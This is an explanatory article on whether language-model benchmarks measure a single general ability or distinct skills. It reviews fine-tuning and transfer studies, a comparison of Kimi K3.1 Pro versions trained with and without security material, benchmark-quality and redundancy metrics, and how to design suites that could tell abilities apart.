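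The researchers used 61 models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, and 24 benchmarks. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they trained a copy of the model for five passes through up to 50,000 examples and kept the version that did best on a validation set. They then compared the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models with the models as released.

| Measure | As released | After the same preparation |
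|---|---|---|
| Mean Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | 75.5% | 87% |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 69% | 85% |
| Mean Kendall's tau between benchmarks and text prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Agreement rose for 95 per cent of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and it rose most for benchmarks that had seemed to be outliers. MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, had its mean tau with the other benchmarks rise from 0.23 before preparation to 0.73 after. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component explained 93 per cent of the variance after preparation, about as much as the first four components combined had explained before.

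The last row of the table compares the benchmarks with text prediction, the task that language models first train on. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted 2025 text from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and research papers. As released, the models' text-prediction rankings agreed only modestly with their benchmark rankings. Much of the mismatch came from models trained to follow instructions, which tend to do better on benchmarks but worse at predicting ordinary text. Among base models, which have had no such training, text-prediction rankings before any fine-tuning had a tau of 0.77 with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning.

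### What the preparation removed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks share a ranking of models, but that unequal preparation hides it. They suspect that the smaller components in released models' scores mostly reflect how much each model was trained on a given kind of task. They describe the remaining dimension as general capability, but leave open whether it is an ability, the scale of the model or something else.

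Preparation removed roughly three quarters of the variance specific to each benchmark, which made the rankings differ, assuming the variance the benchmarks share stayed the same. For normally distributed scores, the tau of 0.51 before preparation corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.72, and the tau of 0.74 after it corresponds to 0.92. If the shared variance is set to 1, the specific variance falls from 1/0.72 − 1 = 0.39 to 1/0.92 − 1 = 0.09.

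This counts against the idea that benchmarks agree because some developers prepare their models better for every test. If that were the cause, equal preparation should have reduced those developers' advantage and lowered the agreement. Practice with the format should also have lowered it if the agreement came mainly from differences in skill at multiple-choice questions. Agreement rose instead, so differences in preparation mostly make rankings differ between benchmarks. However, a short round of fine-tuning cannot make up for years of better training data, so developers' broader efforts could still explain the ranking that remains.

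The rise in agreement also has explanations that involve no general ability. Training on these questions teaches a benchmark's format as well as its subject, so it may mainly have helped models that had already learned the material but could not answer as required. Models that score near chance also rank in an almost random order, so lifting them above chance would make the rankings more reliable and raise the correlations.

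Model size is a more serious problem for the general-ability interpretation, because fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size. The models range from 70 million to about 14 billion parameters. If greater size improves many separate abilities, models given equal practice would rank by size on every benchmark. The Qwen result fits this explanation equally well, since models from one family differ mainly in size and version. A shared question format can't explain the agreement with text prediction, but size could, because larger models also predict text better.

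Preparation may also reveal a separate ability. Zhang and colleagues sorted their benchmarks into six categories and placed two, GSM8K and MathQA, under mathematics.

| Mean Kendall's tau | As released | After the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with MathQA | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics with the other five categories | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Before preparation, model rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed no better with each other than with rankings on the other benchmarks. After preparation, they agreed clearly better with each other, even though GSM8K is free-response and MathQA is multiple-choice. Campbell and Fiske looked for this pattern, in which a shared trait outweighs a difference in method. However, the evidence is a single pair of benchmarks, and averaged over all six categories, the extra agreement between benchmarks with the same label fell slightly,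 from 0.06 to 0.04.

The study covers only small models and mostly older multiple-choice tests. Just two of the 24 benchmarks require the model to write out an answer. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, such as by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this may have increased the agreement they found. A score after fine-tuning measures how well a model can learn a task, whereas someone who uses the model as released wants to know how well it already does the task.

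### Training on mathematics alone

The other way to test for a general ability is to train a model on one subject and look for changes elsewhere. Researchers often choose mathematics because a program can easily check the answers. There are two main training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that end in a correct answer.

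*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compares the two methods on Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same mathematics questions for both. The table gives some of the percentage scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
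| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medical knowledge | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | comprehension, in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | recognizing invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, while supervised fine-tuning raised some and sharply lowered others. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 released models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal states and word choices less than supervised fine-tuning did. They conclude that gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning carry over to other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning often makes a model lose abilities it had.

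Some of these changes are too large to be changes in ability. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50 per cent. A score of 2.3 per cent probably means the scoring program could not read most of the answers. The untrained model may have had the same problem on ACPBench, since both kinds of training raised its score by more than 50 points.

ACPBench also dominates Huan and colleagues' measure of transfer, which is the average relative gain on a group of other benchmarks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. The published value for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks is about 80, which suggests that most of the gain carried over, but without ACPBench the value is about 15. The difference is so large because ACPBench rose to six times its original score, while GPQA and LiveCodeBench rose by little more than a third.

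Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using a benchmark on which the model already answers in the right form before training. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) does this for a model trained to produce mathematical counterexamples. After reinforcement learning, the model's score rose from 13 to 65 per cent on MATH-500 and from 83 to 88 per cent on GSM8K. The smaller gain is better evidence of improved reasoning, because formatting had not been a problem on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning alone left the GSM8K score at 82 per cent.

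### How longer training changes the result

The contrast between the two methods depends on how long training lasts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found weak transfer after one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 20,480 mathematics solutions. Over eight passes, however, scores on several other subjects fell, then recovered and ended higher than they had started. Supervised fine-tuning also did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same questions and number of updates, although the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

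Ren and colleagues also varied the training data for the same Qwen model. "Long working" below means solutions that include false starts and checks. In the arithmetic game, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9).

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
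| Mathematics, long working | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, short solutions | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Arithmetic game, long working | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

The untrained model in the first row scored 60.4 per cent on MATH500 when Huan and colleagues tested it, so the testing method alone can change a score by 17 points.

The arithmetic game contains no science and almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on it raised the GPQA Diamond score by 9 points. It also improved MATH500 more than training on short solutions to real mathematics problems did, but the short solutions helped more on MMLU-Pro, which requires more knowledge, and on IFEval. Ren and colleagues suggest that the game taught a way of working that carried over to other tasks, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. So the training seems to have improved a skill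 that many reasoning tests need, rather than every ability.

Comparing training on mathematics with training on programming comes closest to a direct test of separate abilities. After the same number of passes through a similar set of programming solutions, the model scored 66.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 60.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The mathematics-trained model scored 55.1 and 66.0 per cent. Each model did better in its own subject, which a single ability cannot explain. But training on programming also raised the AIME score from 14.7 to 60.3 per cent, which was almost nine tenths of the gain from training on mathematics. The two models' AIME scores differ by fewer than two of the 30 problems, so the evidence for a large shared ability is stronger than the evidence for two separate ones.

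Transfer also depends on the model. When Ren and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on the same mathematics data, it improved little or got worse on every benchmark. Stronger models learned to check and correct their work, while the weakest mainly learned to write longer answers.

### Gains that travel in one direction

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one each on mathematics, programming and questions that require specialist knowledge. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points on average but lowered scores in the other two areas by 1.8 points. Programming scores rose, but scores on tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking fell. With a different starting model, training on mathematics raised the other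 scores by 1.4 points.

These gains may be so much smaller than those Ren and colleagues reported because the 1.5-billion-parameter model had already trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. It had probably learned to work through problems at length, and what it still had to learn may have been more specific to each subject. Size could also matter, although Hu and colleagues found no sign that gains spread more widely in larger models.

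The copy trained on knowledge questions improved in mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning on any of mathematics, science, logic or puzzles improved the model's mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it was trained on logic and puzzles.

A plausible explanation for this asymmetry is that the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics from its original training text, and almost any practice at solving problems helped it use that knowledge. A general ability is a less plausible explanation, because mathematics practice should have raised that ability too and improved the puzzle scores. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics nearly as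 much as training on mathematics did, which supports the first explanation. Better mathematics scores after training on something else are therefore weak evidence of a general ability.

### Changing the original training text

All these experiments start with a model already trained on a vast amount of text. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch, at 240 million and 1 billion parameters, on nine different mixtures of web pages, program code and reference material. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks in four categories. Among models of the same size, any agreement between benchmarks cannot come from differences in parameter count.

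Among the smaller models, a training mixture that improved one benchmark tended to worsen another in the same category. Among the larger models, benchmarks in the same category tended to improve together. Small models may have to trade one skill for another, while larger models have room for both. Alternatively, some mixtures may be better for everything once a model is large enough to benefit. The larger models also trained on more than four times as much text, so size may not be the cause of the change.

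With only nine mixtures, the Pearson correlation between two unrelated benchmarks would fall between about −0.67 and 0.67 in 95 per cent of cases. Fan and colleagues' results show that benchmarks do not necessarily agree when size is fixed, but the shift from competition to cooperation needs testing on many more mixtures.

### Leaving out one domain: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also leave out training for one domain instead of adding it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did so in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its model Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company left out material related to cyberattacks to limit misuse. Moonshot also trained a version that kept the material, and ran both on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

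| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the material | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material | 90.5% |

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a demanding test in which the model receives a program's source code and a short hint, then has up to three attempts to make the program run code the model has chosen. Moonshot removed security data from reinforcement learning and from an earlier stage of training on general data, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

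The score rose by 57.2 points over Kimi K3 with the security material and by 47.7 points without it. About 83 per cent of the gain therefore remained after the company removed the most relevant training, or about 73 per cent when measured in log-odds, the units of the item response formula. The material still mattered, since removing it doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

This is good evidence that a model can become much better at a task without training aimed at it. It is weaker evidence for one general ability, because exploiting software flaws depends heavily on programming. Better programming alone could explain the gain, with no improvement in abilities such as comprehension or medical knowledge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, so the comparison with Kimi K3 cannot show which domains helped.

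The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is cleaner, but it covers only one model, one domain and one test. Both versions started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so removing the security material did not erase whatever that model had learned about security. The filter may also have missed some relevant material. If the test had only 100 tasks, the 9.5-point gap would be about twice its standard error. To find out whether the security material helped with anything besides hacking, one would need both versions' scores on unrelated subjects.

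## What benchmark suites should contain and what capability claims they support

When a new benchmark ranks models in much the same order as existing ones, some researchers take this as proof that the benchmark is good, while others conclude that it adds nothing. Both can be right, because a reasoning benchmark should agree with other reasoning benchmarks, but if it agrees just as closely with benchmarks of other abilities, it may add little to a general score.

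### Agreement as a sign of quality

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, combine three measures into a quality score for benchmarks:

quality = 0.3 × (agreement + 1)/2 + 0.3 × spread + 0.4 × size consistency.

Agreement is a benchmark's mean Kendall's tau with the other benchmarks in its domain, such as mathematics. Spread reflects how far apart the models' scores are. Size consistency falls when a smaller model answers an item correctly and a larger model from the same family gets it wrong. If this happens in 12 per cent of comparisons, size consistency is exp(−12 × 0.12), or about 0.24.

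A benchmark that measured only general ability would score well on agreement and size consistency, whatever its name, while a careful test of an ability that doesn't improve with model size would score badly on both. Social IQA has the lowest size consistency of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.23, which Qian and colleagues attribute to flaws in its design. They may be right, but the figure would also be low if larger models were no better at judging social situations.

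The formula leaves out agreement with other domains, and the domains themselves are broad. It credits IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, for a mean tau of 0.75 with four other benchmarks, although three of those test academic knowledge or emotional intelligence. Without AIME 2024, whose 30 problems give a noisy ranking, the mathematics benchmarks agree with one another only slightly more, at 0.80. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular, which is partly why they rely on the other two measures.

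*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument to justify a new reasoning benchmark. Its problems are based on Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. One rule might take a token from each of two places and put one token in a third. Models have to work out, for example, the fewest moves that will bring a given number of tokens to one place, or whether the net can reach a state in which no move is possible.

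Across 28 combinations of model and reasoning setting, PetriBench scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Because the index is a general one, the correlation shows only that PetriBench tracks models' general standing. A geography quiz might correlate with the index just as highly. Koussios and colleagues call the result strong external validation that PetriBench captures differences in reasoning, but evidence of that would require a lower correlation with tests of something else, such as knowledge. Of the three indices they tried, PetriBench correlated least with the only one named for reasoning, although that index also requires models to handle long texts.

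The design of PetriBench is better evidence that it tests reasoning. The prompt contains every fact the model needs, so recall is of little use. Predicting the answers from simple features of each net, such as the number of places and tokens, beat a trivial guess by at most 4 percentage points on any task, so models can't do well by using such shortcuts.

Koussios and colleagues also found that the first principal component explains 92 per cent of the variance on easy nets but only 79 per cent on hard ones. They conclude that hard problems reveal different strengths in different models. Noise may explain part of the drop, because half of the 36 configurations score between 21 and 28 per cent on the hard set, close to the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing. Differences among those configurations are mostly luck, which lowers the correlations between tasks.

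### Agreement as a sign of redundancy

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, treat close agreement between benchmarks as duplication. They collected scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of physical AI, which test skills a robot would need, such as judging where objects are in a picture. Two pairs of benchmarks had Spearman correlations of 0.86 and 0.88, and the researchers called the benchmarks in each pair substitutes. For normally distributed scores, these correlations correspond to Kendall's tau values of 0.67 and 0.69. Qian and colleagues describe agreement as high only above 0.70, so neither pair would count as highly consistent in their study.

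Duplicate benchmarks can change which model has the higher average score. RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place both ask a model to point to a location in an image. In an equally weighted average of the 12 benchmarks, pointing therefore gets two twelfths of the weight, while spatial reasoning about video gets one twelfth. Suppose model A scores 80 on both pointing tests and 60 on the other ten, while model B scores 50 on both pointing tests and 65 on the rest. A's average is 63.3 and B's is 62.5. If the two pointing tests count as one, the averages become 61.8 and 63.6, and B moves ahead.

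When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged both pairs of substitutes in this way, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and GPT-4o rose nine. Some models have only eight of the twelve scores, so the two pointing tests can make up a quarter of their average. A benchmark with a wide spread also has more influence on an average of raw scores. The standard deviation is 18 and 20 points on the pointing tests but only 6 on CV-Bench, so scoring one standard deviation above the mean on a pointing test raises a model's average about three times as much as doing so on CV-Bench.

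Navasardyan and Davtyan recognize that merging is not always right. A company that wants a robot to pick up objects may have good reason to give pointing extra weight. But it should choose that weight deliberately, not let it depend on the number of existing pointing benchmarks.

Two benchmarks can also agree closely because both reflect general capability. To check this, one study estimated general capability from nine benchmarks that do not test spatial skills, then removed the part of each physical-AI score that this estimate predicted. The mean Spearman correlation between physical-AI benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but the correlations for some pairs hardly changed.

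| Pair of benchmarks | Original correlation | After removing general capability |
|---|---|---|
| RefSpatial-Bench / Where2Place | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| EmbSpatial / CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ERQA / EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |

ERQA and EmbSpatial agree mainly because both track general capability. The two pointing tests share something more specific, which Navasardyan and Davtyan take to be the ability to point. But they are also the only two of the 12 benchmarks that require image coordinates, while the other ten are multiple-choice. A model that writes coordinates in the wrong format would fail both pointing tests, however well it interpreted the image. Format is less likely to explain the link between EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, because eight other benchmarks use the same format.

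### What a shorter suite loses

If benchmarks overlap so much, a few of them might do the work of many. Navasardyan and Davtyan built a short suite one benchmark at a time. At each step they added the benchmark with the highest value of

usefulness = relative spread of its scores × share of its variance that the chosen benchmarks do not explain.

Four of the twelve benchmarks provided 78.5 per cent of the full set's total usefulness. Where2Place has the second-widest relative spread, but it was not among the four because RefSpatial-Bench was already in the suite. The method's weakness is that it counts noise as new information. Other benchmarks could not predict random scores, so a benchmark that produced them would get the maximum score on the second term. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that noise may make a benchmark hard to predict, but they lack the repeated measurements needed to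 check.

Suites can also save money by using fewer items. Qian and colleagues kept about 35 per cent of the items in their 15 benchmarks, and the resulting ranking correlated with the full one (tau = 0.93). Choosing items at random gave 0.91, so careful selection is hardly necessary if only the overall order matters.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used their dataset WILD, which contains the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They fitted item response models to the answers of 55 language models, then used a few answers from each of the other ten to predict that model's accuracy on tasks it had not yet attempted.

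The method chooses each new item based on the model's earlier answers. In the single-ability version, an item provides slope² × p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the estimated chance that the model answers correctly. With a slope of 1, an item that the model has a 50 per cent chance of getting right provides 0.25 units, nearly three times the 0.09 from an item with a 90 per cent chance. The most accurate version also allows for a few abilities besides the general one, and chooses the items that should most reduce its prediction error.

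The average error across 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after only 16 items and below 6 after 128. Items differ greatly in how much text they need. By favouring informative items that needed little text, Krumdick and colleagues reached an error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

So few items can predict scores this well because one factor accounts for almost 70 per cent of the variance in WILD. But an error of 7 points is too large to separate two leading models whose scores differ by 3, and the average hides differences between tasks. Predictions based on one ability were about as accurate as those based on several when 16 items were used, but with 128 items, using several abilities was more accurate on every task, and its advantage on the mathematics benchmark MATH had grown. A suite that preserved only the general score would therefore lose information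 about mathematical ability. Scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, remained hard to predict with either approach.

A short suite also assumes that new models will have the same pattern of strengths as old ones. If a developer trained a model unusually hard on chemistry, 16 items on other subjects would predict only the chemistry score typical of models with similar answers, and the improvement would go unnoticed. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis. They checked only one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks and found no significant loss of accuracy.

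### A suite that could separate abilities

Existing benchmarks do not vary ability and format independently, so they can't show whether reasoning, knowledge and comprehension are distinct. A suite designed to find out would test every ability in every format. With three abilities and three formats (multiple choice, short answer and written explanation), it would contain nine tests.

Each format should have its own items, drawn at random from a common pool for that ability. Otherwise, scores in two formats might agree only because the formats share questions. The reasoning items should supply all the facts needed to answer them, as PetriBench does, and the knowledge items should require little reasoning. Each of the nine tests should come in two versions, so that the correlation between their scores shows how much of the score is noise.

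The models should be similar in size and release date but come from many developers. Since companies often keep model sizes secret, this would mostly mean using open-weight models. Researchers could instead compare a single model at different reasoning settings, which control how long it works before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 31.3 per cent on PetriBench's hard set at medium effort and 77.8 per cent at extra-high effort, with no change in size, release date or training. If the same extra effort hardly raised its score on a factual test where it still had room to improve, reasoning scores would depend on something that knowledge scores do not.

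The following invented results show what such a suite could reveal.

| Pairs of tests | Number of pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 9 | 0.62 |
| Same format, different ability | 9 | 0.56 |
| Different ability and format | 18 | 0.50 |
| Two versions of the same test | 9 | 0.80 |

If every test has a variance of 1 and the influences add up, a correlation of 0.50 between tests that differ in both ability and format means that half of the variance is common to all nine tests. Sharing an ability adds 0.12 to the correlation, and sharing a format adds 0.06. Noise accounts for 0.20 of the variance, since two versions of the same test correlate at 0.80. The remaining 0.12 is specific to one combination of ability and format, such as multiple-choice reasoning. The three abilities would be distinct, but they would explain much less of the variance than whatever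 all the tests share.

The same figures show why a model's profile of strengths is hard to measure. Suppose someone subtracts each model's knowledge score from its reasoning score, using one test of each in the same format. The general and format parts cancel out. The two abilities contribute 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 to the variance of the difference, while the parts specific to each test and noise contribute 2 × (0.12 + 0.20) = 0.64, so only 27 per cent of the variance reflects ability. Averaging each ability over all three formats cuts the unwanted variance to a third, or 0.21, and raises the share to 53 per cent. With a single format, even tests long enough to eliminate noise would reach only 50 per cent.

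A real suite would also need to be tested on many models. With 40 unrelated models, a single correlation of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.12, which is as large as the effect of ability in this example. Averaging over many pairs of tests only partly reduces the error, because every pair uses the same models.

### What different claims need

When a company announces that its new model "reasons better", it could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

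| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A is better than B on this benchmark | a gap larger than the noise, under stated test conditions |
| A is more capable overall | a higher average over many varied benchmarks, with duplicates merged or deliberately weighted |
| A is better at reasoning in particular | a larger lead on reasoning tests than on knowledge and comprehension tests, in several formats |
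| Reasoning is a separate ability | across many comparable models, closer agreement between reasoning tests in different formats than between reasoning tests and other tests in the same format |

Showing that a model is better at reasoning in particular requires measuring its leads on a common scale, such as standard deviations, because a 10-point lead on an easy test may mean less than a 10-point lead on a hard one. Comparing two models cannot establish that reasoning is a separate ability, because that claim is about models in general. Even with many models, the answer can depend on the method. For example, Zhu counted only one factor but found that three predicted slightly better.

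PetriBench's results for recent models show how far a table of scores can go. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 96.4 | 90.9 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 92.7 | 83.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7 | 52.5 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 84.3 | 70.0 | 58.1 |

At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Claude Opus 5 on this benchmark. Its 6.1-point lead on the hard set is about four times the standard error with 1,600 questions. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5 leads by 26.8 points. A claim about which model is better therefore has to include the effort setting, and preferably the amount of computation too, because Koussios and colleagues found that similarly named settings from different companies often use very different numbers of tokens.

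The table is only modest evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable overall. Its lead at extra-high effort, averaged over the three levels, is about 0.27 standard deviations across the 36 configurations. If scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.94 with the Intelligence Index implies about a 71 per cent chance that the two models rank in the same order on the index. Their actual index scores would be better evidence.

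It is fair to say that GPT-5.6 Sol solves more of these reasoning problems at its highest setting, which is useful to know whether or not reasoning is a separate ability. The table doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at reasoning in particular, because PetriBench has no knowledge or comprehension tests for comparison.

Readers may assume that abilities scored separately are known to be distinct. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of an adult with a good education. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10 points each, taken from a theory that psychologists developed through factor analyses of people's test scores.

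| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, as it would if there were a single general ability. Its scores are very uneven, but this doesn't show that the abilities are separate, since some of the ten sets of tasks may be harder for AI models than others. Reasoning rose the most, by 7 points, but this may also be due to the difficulty of the tasks. Knowledge had little room to rise because GPT-4 already scored 8 out of 10. Factor analyses of human scores can't settle whether language models have separate abilities,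 because abilities that vary separately among people may not do so among models.

The ten scores are still useful as a list of what a system can and can't do, which is what a definition based on human abilities requires. The total is harder to interpret. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because strength in one ability can hide a complete lack of another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and no capacity to store new memories would score 90 per cent. Equal weights also cause the same problem here as in the physical-AI average. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory gets 30 per cent of the total and reasoning gets 10. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, but the result still depends on how finely they divided each area.

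Many benchmark makers offer little evidence that their benchmark measures even the ability named in its title. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of the papers reviewed, 53.4 per cent gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 35.2 per cent compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. Comparing a benchmark with similar ones is also not enough, because it can show convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

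Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers measure the parts of a complex ability separately, check how much the answer format affects scores, and explain how their results differ from those of related benchmarks. GSM8K's makers say that it requires both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues suggest assessing how much each skill contributes.

Checking a new benchmark against others can take little work, because Desai and colleagues have released their models' scores. The maker of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and check whether its scores agree better with those of benchmarks under a rival label than with those under its own, as BBQ's did. For PetriBench, the obvious rival label would be knowledge.

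### Why keep benchmarks that agree

Two benchmarks that usually agree are especially good at revealing an unusual model, which a suite that dropped one of them as redundant could miss. If their scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.95, then once the first score is known, the standard deviation of the second shrinks to √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31, of its original value. A model that scores one original standard deviation below the prediction is then more than three of these smaller deviations below it, which would rarely happen by chance. With a correlation of 0.50, the same shortfall would be unremarkable.

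Such a gap could mean that a developer left out part of the usual training, that a model had seen one benchmark's answers, or that a scoring program could not parse the model's replies. A general average would barely show it. For example, the 9.5-point gap on a hacking test between versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security training would change an average of 20 benchmarks by less than half a point.

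Developers can also weaken the agreement between benchmarks by concentrating on a short suite. Bean and colleagues warn that repeated efforts to improve on a popular benchmark can produce methods that suit that benchmark and little else. If everyone reported the same four tests, those scores could rise while the abilities they once predicted stayed the same. Occasionally testing models on a larger set, including some unpublished items, would help detect this.

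Rankings also don't show whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose, which is what many users most need to know. Suppose two models score 92 and 88 per cent on medical questions, and 61 and 55 per cent on tax law questions. Both tests put the models in the same order. Going by rank correlation alone, one test would seem unnecessary, but an accountant who saw only the medical scores might wrongly trust either model with a tax return.
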